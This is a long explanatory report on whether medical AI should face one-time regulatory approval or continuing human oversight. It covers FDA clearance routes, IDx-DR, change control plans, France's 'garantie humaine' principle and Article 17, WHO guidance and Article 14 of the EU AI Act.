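# Human Oversight of AI: One-Time Approval or Continuous Requirement

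## What approval and oversight mean, and why the choice matters

Human oversight of an AI system means supervision by people who can notice when the system goes wrong and have the power to correct or stop it. Regulators can require it in two ways. They can set up a gate, where a system needs approval before anyone may sell or use it. Or they can impose life-cycle oversight, with duties that last from design through daily use until the system is withdrawn, so that somebody must keep showing that the supervision works. Most regimes mix the two, and the dispute is over which to rely on more.

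The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides what drugs and medical devices companies may sell in the United States, approved its first device using AI in 1995, according to RAPS's *FDA officials outline need for oversight of AI in healthcare, biomedicine*. AdvaMed (2026), the device makers' trade association, counted more than 1,300 approved devices by December 2025. Makers, hospitals, patients and regulators now disagree about what oversight should follow approval.

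### Three things people call oversight

"Human oversight" can refer to an authority supervising a product and its maker, an organisation supervising its own use of the product, or a person supervising individual outputs. For a program that looks for signs of cancer on chest X-rays, the authority might be the FDA, the organisation a hospital, and the person a radiologist. *Navigating convergence and divergence between the EU MDR and EU AI Act* (Chakraborty and Setty, 2026) explains that the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, calls the company that develops or markets a system its provider, and the hospital that runs it under its own authority a deployer. EU medical device law instead refers to users, the individuals who operate the device.

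Each kind of supervision can face a single check or continuing ones.

| Who supervises what | One check | Continuing checks |
|---|---|---|
| An authority supervises a product | The FDA reviews the maker's test results before the product goes on sale | The maker keeps reporting injuries and malfunctions to the FDA for as long as it sells the product |
| An organisation supervises its own use | A hospital committee approves a tool for one department | The hospital compares the tool's results with final diagnoses every month |
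| A person supervises individual outputs | Before sale, the maker tests whether doctors notice wrong outputs | The hospital tracks how often its doctors overrule the tool, and looks into it when the rate collapses |

A doctor can review outputs every day for years without anyone checking whether the review still has any effect. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the EU's privacy authority for its own institutions, addresses this problem in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), which defines human oversight as at least one person who monitors the system, evaluates its decisions and can intervene. The EDPS considers real-time supervision the most consequential kind because the person can still act before the output takes effect. Article 14 of the AI Act requires such supervision for high-risk systems. But if the person accepts an output mainly because a machine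 produced it, a tendency called automation bias, the EDPS regards the decision as automated in effect. Its example is a tool that police in Durham, England, deployed in 2017 to rate suspects' risk of reoffending. Officers had the final say on custody or rehabilitation, but in practice they frequently followed the score.

Organisations face a similar problem. Erpenbach (2026), who studies governance in companies that use AI, points out that a system reviewed for one purpose may keep its internal approval and documentation even as its actual use changes.

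People who supervise an AI system can review all of its outputs or only some. UK rules on medical radiation require per-decision review. Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026) explain in *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* that a human must be the final signatory on each report, so a hospital cannot legally let software report an X-ray alone. They also consider what would have to replace that signature if the law changed, and one of their suggestions is sampled review, in which radiologists re-read a random selection of the films that the software called normal. Per-decision review gives a reviewer who is paying attention a chance to catch an error in any patient's report in time. Sampled review comes too late for most patients with a missed finding, but it gives the hospital an error rate it can act on.

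### What reviewers examine at the gate, and what they miss

Reviewers deciding whether to approve a device start from the maker's claims. *AI in imaging*, an overview from 2024, explains that how much performance data a regulator wants depends on what the maker says the device can do. Regulators look for those claims in the statement of intended use, the instructions and marketing, including social media posts. They then compare the claims with test evidence, and may also examine design features and training. When the FDA authorised IDx-DR, a system that screens for diabetic eye disease, in 2018, it required the maker to train users to take good images (Gerke, Babic and colleagues, 2020, *The need for a system view to regulate artificial intelligence/machine learning-based software*). An authorisation covers a stated use, patient population, type of input and operating environment, according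 to *Artificial Intelligence in Neurology*, a review from November 2026.

The evidence behind an approval can be thin. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched a trial registry and the medical literature for every AI device that the FDA had cleared or approved by early December 2025. He could link 34 of the 1,357 devices to registered prospective trials, and three to an evaluation of outcomes such as deaths or readmissions. His search would miss tests that companies ran privately and submitted to the FDA, but *The illusion of safety*, a 2025 review of the agency's public files, found that those files also often lacked details of testing procedures and validation groups.

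If the evidence is good, one-time approval makes most sense for a locked model. By the FDA's definition, which Gerke and colleagues quote, such a model always gives the same output for the same input and doesn't change with use, so it remains the model that reviewers tested. Most medical AI in use is still effectively locked, according to *From image biomarkers to treatment decisions*, a review from October 2026.

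Locking a product makes it harder to improve. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices* (Li, Williams and colleagues, 2023) describes the conflict developers face between improving a product continually and keeping it unchanged long enough to collect safety evidence. Gerke and colleagues add that makers had reason to avoid updates altogether, since a new review costs money and asking for one signals that the current version has a defect. The FDA has since eased this problem with predetermined change control plans, which let a maker get some future changes approved in advance.

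A locked model's performance can still change when patients, equipment or practice no longer match the data it was built on. This is called drift. *Continuous assurance for AI-driven clinical decision support systems* distinguishes two forms. In dataset drift, the inputs change, for example because a laboratory buys new instruments and its readings shift. In concept drift, the relationship between inputs and outcomes changes, for example because new treatment guidelines alter what happens to patients with a given set of readings. The FDA's *Request For Public Comment* (2025) acknowledges that the usual premarket evidence, from retrospective tests and static benchmarks, is not designed to predict behaviour in changing real-world settings.

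Reviewers also see little of the local workflow. Gerke and colleagues describe how the US Medicare programme paid hospitals in the early 2000s to use computer-aided detection on mammograms. Doctors did no better with the software than without it, and in some respects did worse, because of how they interacted with it. Gerke and colleagues also give a hypothetical case in which a regulator approves a tool on the understanding that a doctor can always overrule it, and an insurer then decides to pay only for what the tool recommends. The doctor still has the formal right to overrule the tool, but it is hard to use in practice.

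Their most instructive example is an update to a bedside monitor that warns when a patient is about to become unstable. The maker retrains it to warn 15 minutes earlier, with the same sensitivity and false-alarm rate. Tests would show only an improvement, but nurses and doctors who see a stable patient for 15 minutes after an alarm may come to doubt and discount the alarms. Only observing staff at work would settle whether the new version is better. Attention also varies over the day as staff tire of alerts, and no file a maker submits can determine how attentive users will be three years later.

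### The same test in two clinics

A test's performance can change substantially even when its software stays the same. Suppose two clinics each use the same locked test on 1,000 people. The test has 90% sensitivity (the share of sick patients it flags) and 90% specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears). The disease affects 10% of patients at one clinic and 2% at the other.

| Per 1,000 patients | 10% have the disease | 2% have the disease |
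|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease | 100 | 20 |
| True positives | 90 | 18 |
| Missed cases | 10 | 2 |
| False positives | 90 | 98 |
| Share of positive results that are right | 50% | about 16% |

If p is the share of patients with the disease, the share of positive results that are correct is 0.9p / (0.9p + 0.1(1 − p)). The 0.9 and 0.1 are properties of the test, while p depends on the clinic's patients.

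Every figure in the approval file remains true in the second clinic, but roughly five in six positive results there are false alarms. A doctor who follows them up may reasonably start to give positive results less time, even though 18 of them are real cases. Negative results become slightly more reliable, rising from 98.8% to 99.8% correct. A regulator can help by specifying the intended population in the approval, but somebody still has to notice when a clinic's patients no longer fit that description.

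The example is mild because it holds sensitivity and specificity constant, when in practice they change too. *AI-enabled cardiovascular devices*, a paper from March 2026, lists differences in disease prevalence, scanner hardware, labelling habits and workflow among the causes of shifts in performance after deployment. Specificity can also be much lower than the example's 90%. Nash and colleagues cite studies in which makers or researchers tuned X-ray software to miss almost nothing. Sensitivity was above 99%, but specificity was between 28% and 67%, which means the software flagged between a third and nearly three quarters of the films that had nothing wrong.

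### The case for the gate

The strongest argument for requiring approval before sale is that it gives regulators power over companies. *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), a study by the AI Now Institute, a US policy research group, describes premarket approval as potentially the most powerful point for a regulator to intervene. A drug company cannot earn anything from a new drug until the FDA approves it, so it has every reason to produce the evidence the agency wants. Once a drug is on the market, the FDA can still monitor it and seek a recall, but the AI Now Institute finds that the agency is significantly less able to act at that stage and has been less successful when it tries. AI companies that face only fines after the fact can budget for them.

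Approval gates also build expertise. The AI Now Institute draws on the legal scholar Amy Kapczynski, who argues that nobody knew much about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a reason to find out. The American Hospital Association's *AHA Letter to FDA on AI enabled Medical Devices* (2025) warns that rural and safety-net hospitals may lack the staff to evaluate AI at all. One competent federal review can spare thousands of hospitals from attempting their own.

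Device makers care more about certainty. AdvaMed argues that innovation thrives when oversight is transparent, predictable and able to keep pace with technology. It does not oppose monitoring. When the FDA asked in 2025 for views on real-world performance, AdvaMed replied that existing quality-system rules already provide for surveillance after sale and that "duplicative or prescriptive" additions could harm safety and innovation, as MedTech Dive reported. The Medical Device Manufacturers Association went further, suggesting that locked models may carry lower risk and need no postmarket monitoring. But locking a model removes only one source of change, as the example of the two clinics shows.

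One-time approval also makes responsibility clear, because one company applies for one stated use and answers for it. Some of that clarity comes from leaving out other people involved. Li and colleagues observe that EU device law names the manufacturer as the main party responsible for compliance, and they count this as a gap because different actors handle an AI device's data, training and operation.

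### The case for continuing duties

Gerke and colleagues argue that regulators should assess the whole system of software, staff, payers and workflow, and that approval should be tentative and open to re-evaluation. They compare a hospital's adoption of an AI tool to hiring more than to buying, because employers keep assessing the people they hire. In *Algorithms on Regulatory Lockdown in Medicine*, largely the same team (Babic, Gerke and colleagues) urged regulators to focus on continuous monitoring and spend less effort on plans for future changes to an algorithm.

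Taken to its conclusion, the argument would mean approving a tool separately for each hospital. Britain's fertility regulator offers a loose precedent. It licenses individual clinics for mitochondrial replacement (a technique that prevents a mother from passing on certain diseases) and also approves its use for each patient. Gerke and colleagues admit that no regulator could do this for medical AI today. They would settle for more tests of how staff react to the tool, along with continuing monitoring, periodic retraining, inspections and reviews of usage statistics.

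Others reach a similar position from experience of care. In its *Washington Download* (2025), the medical informatics association AMIA backs continuous monitoring after sale across different populations and settings. MedTech Dive quoted Dan Noyes, a healthcare AI strategist who lives with a chronic condition, telling the FDA that for patients approval "is not the finish line — it is the starting line". Even the AI Now Institute, which strongly supports upfront approval, accepts that a drug is fixed while many AI systems vary and need ongoing monitoring.

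There is less agreement about who should do the work. The American Hospital Association wants makers to do it because hospitals often cannot examine how the products they buy work, and the American College of Surgeons also wants vendors to do it. In a journal article that RAPS summarised, FDA officials doubted that regulators could manage it, because the scale of recurrent evaluation that AI needs "could be beyond any current regulatory scheme". This is the most serious objection to continuing duties, since they protect no one if nobody has the staff to carry them out or enforce them.

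### Monitoring as a reason to weaken the gate

Regulators therefore take a risk if they accept a promise of monitoring in place of premarket review, because they give up their strongest power in exchange for a weaker one. A petition to the FDA in October 2025 proposed almost exactly this for several kinds of radiology software. According to ACR, the professional body of American radiologists, the petition would let a manufacturer with at least one cleared product of this type launch similar ones without premarket review, within certain limits, in exchange for post-market monitoring.

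In a letter of 1 April 2026, the FDA denied a request to exempt radiology AI devices from 510(k) clearance. It cited variable device performance, the risk of false results and the limitations of postmarket monitoring, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices*. In passages quoted in AuntMinnie's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*, the agency also rejected the idea that an earlier clearance provides assurance about a company's later products. It noted that a manufacturer may hold a clearance without being proficient in the methods behind the cleared device, let alone those a future device would need.

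The pressure continues in milder forms. The American Hospital Association has asked the FDA to let makers who submit detailed monitoring plans cover more uses of a product with fewer applications. The FDA would still review products before approval, and the monitoring plan would be part of that review. Harvey (2026), in *Sharp focus*, writes that in 2026 the UK, the EU and the US all moved more of their oversight of medical AI from the approval stage to the period when products are in use. He expects patients and developers to benefit only if somebody enforces the monitoring and pays for it.

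## France and the WHO: human supervision before and after the algorithm

In France, the idea of supervising medical AI before and after approval dates from 2017. Ethik-IA, an initiative co-founded by the health policy academic David Gruson, proposed the principle of *garantie humaine*, or human guarantee. People would supervise an algorithm both while its makers develop it and while clinicians use it on patients. When Gruson appeared before deputies of the Assemblée nationale, France's lower house, the chair introduced Ethik-IA's approach as a third way between overprotection and deregulation.

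Gruson helped get the idea into official documents. Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Intelligence artificielle et santé, les propositions d'Ethik A* (January 2018) reported that Ethik-IA wanted patients to know when doctors used an algorithm in diagnosis. Ethik-IA also planned a "human guarantee telemedicine" scheme with the French telemedicine society. The think tank Terra Nova later took up that scheme. Its *IA et santé* (2024) proposes that specialists working remotely check AI results under a strict, traceable protocol, so that patients far from a specialist can still get a specialist diagnosis.

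On 25 September 2018, the CCNE, France's national ethics committee for health and the life sciences, gave the human guarantee its decisive endorsement in opinion 129. The committee was preparing for the next revision of the bioethics law, which Parliament has rewritten several times since 1994. It asked Parliament to put the guarantee into statute, which would require human supervision of any use of digital technology in health care and a human contact for any patient who wanted one. Gruson told the deputies that he had co-led the working group behind most of the opinion's AI content, so the CCNE's backing shows that the idea had won official support but is not an independent assessment of the idea.

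### How a human guarantee college works

Gruson describes the mechanism in *Pilotage par les données et l'IA en santé*, an article from August 2022. Professionals, patients and designers first agree on the critical points at which people will supervise the system. Gruson thinks supervising every step would block innovation, so people supervise only these points. Bodies called human guarantee colleges can then carry out the supervision.

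For the chest X-ray software from the previous section, an upstream point might be the choice of training films, where a radiologist could object that too few came from the portable machines used on very sick patients. A downstream point might be a regular comparison of the software's reports with the patients' final diagnoses. The software would run between those points without the college's involvement, although the law might still require a doctor to sign each report.

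On 1 February 2023, AP-HP, Paris's public hospital group, and Ethik-IA put the principle of human guarantee (*garantie humaine*) into practice by launching a label for AI products that conform to it. *Lancement du premier label européen de conformité en garantie humaine de l'IA*, in Le Quotidien du Médecin, describes a college of suppliers, users and patient representatives who review case files after the fact, which is a form of sampled review.

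The college's most original feature is its mix of members. Doctors know what a wrong result would have meant for treatment, suppliers can trace it to a fault in the product, and patient representatives may ask about harms that neither group would count as an error. But suppliers also have a commercial interest in the college's conclusions. Gruson's article sets no meeting schedule or minimum number of files and gives the college no power to suspend a tool, so a hospital would have to settle all of this itself.

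The number of files a college reviews strongly affects the chance that its sample includes a serious error by the software. If the software makes such errors in a share e of cases and the college draws n files at random, the chance that the sample includes at least one is 1 − (1 − e)ⁿ.

| Serious errors | Chance that 30 files contain at least one | Files needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 case in 10 | 96% | 29 |
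| 1 case in 50 | 45% | 149 |
| 1 case in 200 | 14% | 598 |

A college that read 30 files at each meeting would almost certainly find a gross failure. It would probably miss an error that affects one patient in 200, even though a hospital running the software on 20,000 patients a year would have about 100 such errors. The table's figures also depend on members recognising the errors they see. Members could improve their odds by picking suspicious files, such as those where the doctor and the software disagreed, but that sample would not give an error rate for the product as a whole. Finding rare problems takes routine monitoring of all the data, so a college is probably better suited to deciding what to do about a problem once it is found.

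### A continuing principle in a one-time assessment

The Haute Autorité de santé (HAS), the national health authority, made one of the first practical uses of the human guarantee principle. Gruson reports that in October 2020 HAS included it in a self-assessment grid for medical devices that use AI. Makers complete the grid before the public insurance system agrees to reimburse their product.

That gives the principle some financial force, since a maker that wants French public money has to explain how people will supervise its device. But it also means that a continuing duty is assessed at the application stage, when a maker can describe a well-designed college that has not yet reviewed any patient files.

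In OPECST's *Examen du rapport d'information sur l'évaluation de la loi bioéthique de 2021* (2026), the record of a meeting of Parliament's office for assessing science and technology, the deputy Gérard Leseul explained that HAS evaluates AI devices only when someone applies for reimbursement, and that these devices are a very small minority of the digital tools used in care. He added that HAS could not possibly evaluate every tool. It can also act indirectly, by certifying hospitals and by evaluating medical procedures that use AI. Certification looks more promising for a principle about daily use, because it applies to the organisation that runs the system.

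### What Article 17 requires

The government introduced its bioethics bill in July 2019. At a hearing that September, the committee chair noted that a bioethics law would address AI for the first time (Assemblée nationale, 2019). The bill's explanatory statement referred to a guarantee of human intervention. Gruson and Granger (2020) described two parts of the bill's article on AI, as it then stood, in *Vers la régulation de l'intelligence artificielle par la garantie humaine*: informing the patient, and human intervention in the way the AI works.

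The second part became much weaker. On 28 May 2021 deputies adopted *Amendement n° 1042*, by their rapporteur, Berta (2021), which replaced four paragraphs of the article with three. Its wording is close to that of the law of 2 August 2021, where the provision became Article 17. Gruson acknowledges that the enacted text does not contain the words "garantie humaine", and regards this as the normal relation between a general ethical principle and the specific legal duties that carry it out. But the duties he quotes are narrower than the principle.

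| | The principle, as Gruson describes it | Article 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | Doctors tell them in advance that AI will be part of their care | The professional who decides to use the device makes sure that they know about it and, where relevant, about the resulting interpretation |
| Clinicians | They help choose the points of supervision | They know that the device processes data this way, and can see the patient data it used and the results |
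| Designers | They help choose the points of supervision | They make sure that users can get an explanation of how the system works |
| Supervision in use | People supervise the system in real conditions and keep traceable records | The quoted provisions contain no express duty to monitor the system |

Even the duty to inform patients is a little looser than the principle. Berta's amendment required professionals to make sure the patient had been told beforehand, but the sentence Gruson quotes from the final law omits "beforehand".

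Gruson argues that the duties are elements of human supervision, although he concedes that the legislature defined this side less precisely. He has a point, since doctors cannot question inputs or results they cannot see. But access makes supervision possible without ensuring that it happens. A hospital could inform every patient, give its doctors all the data and buy software with excellent explanations, yet never check whether the results had worsened since installation. The quoted duties would not require it to set up a college.

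French commentary has often described Article 17 more generously. Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Quelle responsabilité pour le médecin* reported that it writes the human guarantee into the public health code. The piece also quoted a lawyer, Cécile Théard-Jallu, who summed up the idea as humans keeping control of the machine and remaining central to the decision. Her summary fairly describes what Ethik-IA wanted, but a doctor looking for a legal duty to supervise AI in use would find little in Article 17 to rely on.

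The ethics committees kept working on the subject after the law passed. At the Prime Minister's request, France had set up a pilot committee on digital ethics, the CNPEN, under the CCNE in December 2019, and medical diagnosis in the age of AI was one of the first three questions the government sent it. The two bodies answered jointly in the CCNE's opinion 141, dated 24 November 2022, which the CCNE's *Rapport d'activité 2023-2024* lists under the title *Diagnostic médical et Intelligence artificielle*. Leseul later told OPECST that digital ethics work of recent years had produced five requirements for AI in care, including effective human control, with final responsibility always resting with the professional. This places responsibility on the individual doctor, whereas Ethik-IA's colleges would have doctors share it with suppliers and patients.

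### The WHO's "human warranty"

The World Health Organization (WHO) adopted the French idea more directly than the French statute did. Its guidance on the ethics and governance of AI for health, published on 28 June 2021, uses the term "human warranty" under the principle of responsibility and accountability. Under this approach, patients and clinicians help evaluate a technology during development and deployment. The WHO describes applying regulatory principles before and after the algorithm, at points of human supervision that professionals, patients and designers identify through discussion.

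Gruson explains *garantie humaine* in almost the same words, including the unusual image of a stream with the algorithm in the middle, which is good evidence of French influence. The WHO also wanted regulators or other supervisory authorities to ultimately validate the participants' work. But its guidance is not binding, so a health ministry can adopt the human warranty, adapt it or ignore it.

In 2024 the WHO published guidance on large multimodal models, general-purpose systems that can take in several kinds of data, such as text and images, and produce varied outputs. It restated its earlier principles and kept the substance of this one, including evaluation by patients and clinicians and human supervision before and after the algorithm.

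The method is harder to apply to general-purpose models. The designers of a chest X-ray tool know roughly who will use it and for what, so they can agree with radiologists on where to check it. The developer of a general-purpose model may never meet the doctors who use it. One doctor might ask it to summarise a letter and another to suggest a dose, and the critical points would differ. Someone closer to the patient, most likely the hospital or the company that builds a medical product on the model, would have to organise the discussion.

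### Did the idea shape Article 14 of the EU AI Act?

Gruson writes that the European Commission took up the human guarantee in its White Paper on AI of 19 February 2020, and that Article 14 of the draft AI Act of April 2021 established the same principle. The draft article requires makers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them in use. Gruson treats *garantie humaine* and "human oversight" as translations of each other. *Vers une intelligence artificielle éthique et certifiée*, an article in Le Quotidien du Médecin, also reported that Article 14 introduced the human guarantee, which it said Ethik-IA had promoted since 2017.

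The dates allow for some influence. Opinion 129 came out about three months before the first public draft from the rival source, the EU's High-Level Expert Group on AI, and about six months before that group's final guidelines of April 2019. France also had ways to make its views heard in Brussels, such as CNPEN's *Consultation sur le Livre blanc sur l'intelligence artificielle*, a formal reply to the Commission's White Paper in June 2020. But the White Paper had already listed human oversight among its proposed requirements for high-risk AI, so that reply can't be where the idea came from.

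The expert group's guidelines, a better-documented route, list human agency and oversight as the first of seven requirements and describe three forms of oversight. With a human in the loop, a person can intervene in every decision cycle, which the group considered often impossible or undesirable. With a human on the loop, people can intervene during design and monitor the system in operation. A human in command oversees the system's overall activity and wider effects, and can decide whether, when and how to use it.

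The second form already covers supervision both at the design stage and in real use, so the resemblance Gruson points to fits the expert group's text as well as his own. The Commission referred to the group's seven requirements in the White Paper, and in the memorandum accompanying the 2021 proposal it wrote that it had derived the minimum requirements for high-risk systems from the group's guidelines, which more than 350 organisations had piloted.

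The White Paper's examples also have little in common with a French college. One is a refusal of social security benefits that takes effect only after a person has reviewed it. In another, software rejects a credit card application at once, but the applicant can ask for human review afterwards. The other two are driverless cars, one with a stop button and one that stops operating when visibility is too poor for its sensors. The General Data Protection Regulation had already given people a right to human intervention in certain fully automated decisions, so the Commission had a closer precedent in EU law than in French health policy.

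Only the French proposal for a human guarantee included agreement between professionals, patients and designers on critical points, and colleges that meet to review files. Neither feature is in Article 14. Even the French version of the Act calls the requirement *contrôle humain*, the ordinary term for human control. The ideas that the two texts share were available from several sources.

Leseul made a more modest claim to OPECST in June 2026, that French ethical thinking on AI had helped shape the European framework. This is plausible because many French experts and institutions took part in the debate. But he did not single out the human guarantee, and French legislators have some reason to see their own country's influence in European law. The available evidence supports counting Ethik-IA among the early advocates of human oversight, but not calling its principle the origin of Article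 14. French practitioners also use the expert group's vocabulary. Hub France IA's *L'IA Éthique en pratique* (2024), a guide for organisations that build or use AI, devotes a section to each of the group's three forms of oversight.

### Parliament's verdict in 2026

The 2021 law required Parliament to evaluate its application within four years. OPECST examined the resulting report, which runs to about 400 pages, on 25 June 2026. Leseul said that the law's treatment of AI had been at a very early stage and had gone no further than a right to information for patients and professionals. His fellow rapporteur Dominique Voynet said that the law had brought many changes in the other fields it covered, but not in AI, whose use had exploded after Parliament examined the bill. The human guarantee does not appear in the AI passages of the meeting record or in the report's official summary.

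The rapporteurs' account suggests that Article 17 has already fallen behind practice. A growing number of professionals use conversational AI to help with decisions, including what to prescribe. The article applies to medical devices, so it seems not to cover a general chatbot that isn't marketed as one, even when a doctor asks it about a patient's treatment. Leseul also expected "agentic" systems, which can plan and carry out a series of actions on their own, to begin coordinating appointments or following patients over long periods. A doctor who sees only the final result would have trouble spotting where such a system went wrong.

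Training is another weak point. Leseul described a worrying delay in teaching future health professionals how AI works and what ethical and legal duties come with it. This matters more in France than it might elsewhere, because the duties in Article 17 depend on clinicians using what they receive. A doctor who can see the data and results but can't recognize a suspicious pattern is a weak safeguard.

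In *L'évaluation de l'application de la loi n° 2021-1017 du 2 août 2021*, Leseul, Berthet and colleagues (2026) responded with recommendations that rely mostly on existing institutions. They want better initial and continuing training, and minimum technical specifications for AI used in the medical procedures that HAS evaluates. They also want the state to review regularly whether medical liability rules still suit the technology.

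Their most useful proposal for oversight after approval is an annual public report on French health authorities' monitoring, inspections and penalties under the EU AI Act. The report would show whether anyone is enforcing the continuing duties, which neither the HAS grid nor Article 17 can do. To show whether doctors and hospitals are catching errors, the authorities would also need to collect results from the places where the systems are used.

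Parliament may get another chance to write human supervision of AI during use into French law at the next bioethics revision, planned for 2028. Voynet expects AI to have a larger place in that revision. The CCNE has since published its opinion 153, which covers AI among other subjects. In its *États généraux de la bioéthique 2026*, the committee calls that opinion a "compass" for drafting the new law.

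## United States: medical devices and planned changes

American law concentrates on the AI device and its maker, whereas French law gives clinicians information about the device and relies on them to use it well. The Bipartisan Policy Center (2025), a Washington think tank, explains that the FDA treats AI as a medical device if the maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease, and typically does not regulate scheduling and billing software. A company with an AI medical device has three main routes to market.

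| Route | Typical device | What the maker must show |
|---|---|---|
| 510(k) clearance | Moderate risk, similar to a device already legally on sale (the predicate) | The new device is substantially equivalent to the predicate |
| De Novo classification | Low or moderate risk, with no predicate | General rules, plus any special controls the FDA sets, give reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness |
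| Premarket approval (PMA) | Highest risk | Scientific evidence, usually including clinical trials, gives reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness |

Two devices are substantially equivalent if they share an intended use and any difference in technology raises no new kind of question about safety or effectiveness. According to the American Hospital Association, over 96% of AI devices took the 510(k) route. The FDA therefore assessed nearly all of them by comparison with an older device, which may itself have reached the market the same way.

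Each route is designed for a product that stays the same after review. Reviewers examine one version, and the law specifies when the maker must submit the product again. A company with a 510(k) clearance must file again if a change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or if the intended use changes in a major way. This works for a locked model because the maker decides when it changes. A model that learned from each day's patients would either require constant filings or change between them without review. The Norwegian Directorate of Health noted that, as of November 2024, the FDA had not approved any device that learns continuously.

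### IDx-DR: a trial in place of a human reader

IDx-DR, which the FDA authorised in April 2018, shows how much can depend on a one-time approval. Diabetes can damage the retina long before the patient notices, so people with diabetes need regular checks, normally by an eye specialist. With IDx-DR, a member of staff in a primary care office photographs both eyes and the software analyses the images, without a clinician having to read them. If the software detects more than mild disease, the patient is referred to a specialist. If the result is negative, the patient is tested again in 12 months.

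The evidence came from a trial published in 2018 by Michael Abràmoff, the ophthalmologist who founded the company, and his colleagues. They locked the software and enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no known retinal disease at ten primary care sites. Clinic staff with no experience of eye imaging took the pictures after a short standard training. Specialist photographers then took wider, more detailed images of the same patients, which a reading centre in Wisconsin graded. The researchers could compare the software's results with the reading centre's for 819 people.

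| | Reading centre found more than mild disease | Reading centre did not |
|---|---|---|
| Software positive | 173 | 65 |
| Software negative | 25 | 556 |

The software detected the disease in 173 of the 198 patients who had it, a sensitivity of 87.4%, and correctly cleared 556 of the 621 others, a specificity of 89.5%. The trial had recruited extra high-risk patients. After correcting for this, the researchers reported a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7%, above their targets of 85% and 82.5%. The 95% confidence interval for sensitivity ran from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the true figure could be below the target.

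A specialist would examine all 238 people with a positive result and dismiss the 65 false alarms. The 581 people with a negative result would go home and be screened again in a year. About 4% of those negative results were wrong, and in routine use the clinic couldn't tell which, because nobody looks at the photographs. When the FDA announced the decision, it noted that about half of Americans with diabetes did not see an eye doctor every year. For those patients the realistic alternative was no examination at all, which makes it easier to defend accepting some undetected errors.

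The FDA also limited its authorisation to adults aged 22 and over without a previous diagnosis, and warned against using the software to screen pregnant women or people who already had symptoms such as blurred vision.

IDx-DR had no predicate device, so it went through the De Novo route, and the FDA wrote special controls for the whole new class of retinal diagnostic software. Manufacturers must test whether their training enables users to operate the device. They also need a protocol that identifies how large a change in the technical specifications could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. IDx-DR's maker, now called Digital Diagnostics, submitted later versions, which the FDA cleared through 510(k) in 2021 and 2022. The controls do not require a specialist to re-read a sample of the images classified as negative, which would be the most direct check on a system that works without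 a human reader.

### From the 2019 paper to a law on change plans

Applying to the FDA for every significant update is slow, and in April 2019 the agency proposed an alternative for machine-learning software in a discussion paper. A maker would describe in advance what it expected to change and how it would control the risks. If the FDA agreed, the maker could make those changes without a new application, while monitoring the software's performance in real use.

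In the paper, the FDA planned to keep using a risk table from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), through which national regulators align their rules. In the American Medical Association's *FDA must guard against bias in AI, focus on patient outcomes*, the association's chief executive, James Madara, objected that the table did not account for whether a fully autonomous system was running without humans able to intervene. IDx-DR, an autonomous system, had been on the market for a year by then.

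In October 2021 the FDA, Health Canada and the UK's medicines and devices regulator published ten principles of good machine learning practice. Most concern work before sale, such as keeping test data separate from training data and choosing study participants who resemble the intended patients. Two broader principles are that makers should assess how the human and the AI perform as a team, and that they should monitor deployed models and manage the risks of retraining.

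The principles are not binding, but they have spread. In January 2025 IMDRF issued its own ten, which cover the same ground, including the human-AI team and the monitoring of deployed models, and put more stress on understanding the intended use from the start. Regulators well beyond the original three countries therefore now share a vocabulary in which monitoring is part of good development. IMDRF's principles do not include a procedure for approving changes in advance. The FDA and its Canadian and British partners had addressed advance approval separately in October 2023, in five principles under which change plans should be bounded, based on risk and evidence, transparent and designed for the product's whole life.

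In December 2022, Congress added section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The section lets the FDA approve a predetermined change control plan along with a device, and the maker then needs no new application for any change consistent with the plan. The FDA may require the plan to include labelling, performance requirements for the changes, and notification if the device does not work as intended under the plan.

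The FDA issued draft guidance on predetermined change control plans for AI devices in April 2023 and final guidance in December 2024. A comparison by the law firm King & Spalding, *FDA Publishes Final Predetermined Change Control Plan Guidance*, found the two largely consistent. RAPS (2024) reported that the final text covered AI-enabled software generally, where the draft had concentrated on machine learning, and added a section on version control. The agency reissued the guidance on 18 August 2025. National Law Review's *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP* (2025) calls the December text "initial guidance", but it was already final. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, explain that the reissued guidance sets out how the agency reviews plans under all three routes to market and when a change still needs a new submission.

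Section 515C applies to all kinds of devices. FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* includes final guidance on change plans for all medical devices on its A-list, the documents the agency's device centre most wants to publish.

### One update under a change plan

Suppose a company sells eye-screening software similar to IDx-DR, which the FDA has cleared for use with one model of camera. The company wants to retrain the software to reduce false alarms and also add support for a second camera.

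Its plan opens with a description of modifications, which names both changes and sets their limits. The software will still check the same group of adults for the same disease, and any new camera must match a listed resolution and field of view. A general promise to "improve performance" would be too vague, because the FDA expects modifications that the maker can verify and validate.

The next part, the modification protocol, covers data, retraining, testing and release. The company might commit to testing on images from five clinics that supplied none of the training data. A new version would pass if it raised fewer false alarms, caught at least 87% of diseased patients and performed no worse in any listed age or ethnic group. The protocol would also specify how clinics learn about the update, what the company monitors afterwards and how it restores the old version if something goes wrong.

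The impact assessment then weighs the benefits and risks of each change, alone and combined. Retraining to reduce false alarms could make the software miss more disease. The new camera could produce darker images for some patients. Even if each change is harmless alone, a version retrained on images from the old camera could do badly with the new one.

| What the company wants to release | Does the plan cover it? |
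|---|---|
| A retrained version that passes every test | Yes |
| A retrained version that catches only 84% of diseased patients | No, because it failed the protocol |
| Support for a second camera that meets the listed specifications and passes the tests | Yes |
| Support for a smartphone camera with lower resolution | No, because the camera is outside the description |
| Detection of glaucoma as well | No, because this is a new intended use |
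| Software that retrains itself separately at each clinic | No, because the plan describes one version for every clinic |

The size of the test set matters as much as the pass mark. If the software detects the disease in a share p of n patients who have it, the 95% confidence interval is roughly p ± 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n). For a result of 87%, the interval is about 85% to 89% with 800 diseased patients, but 78% to 96% with 50. With only 50 patients, a version that misses more than a fifth of cases could pass.

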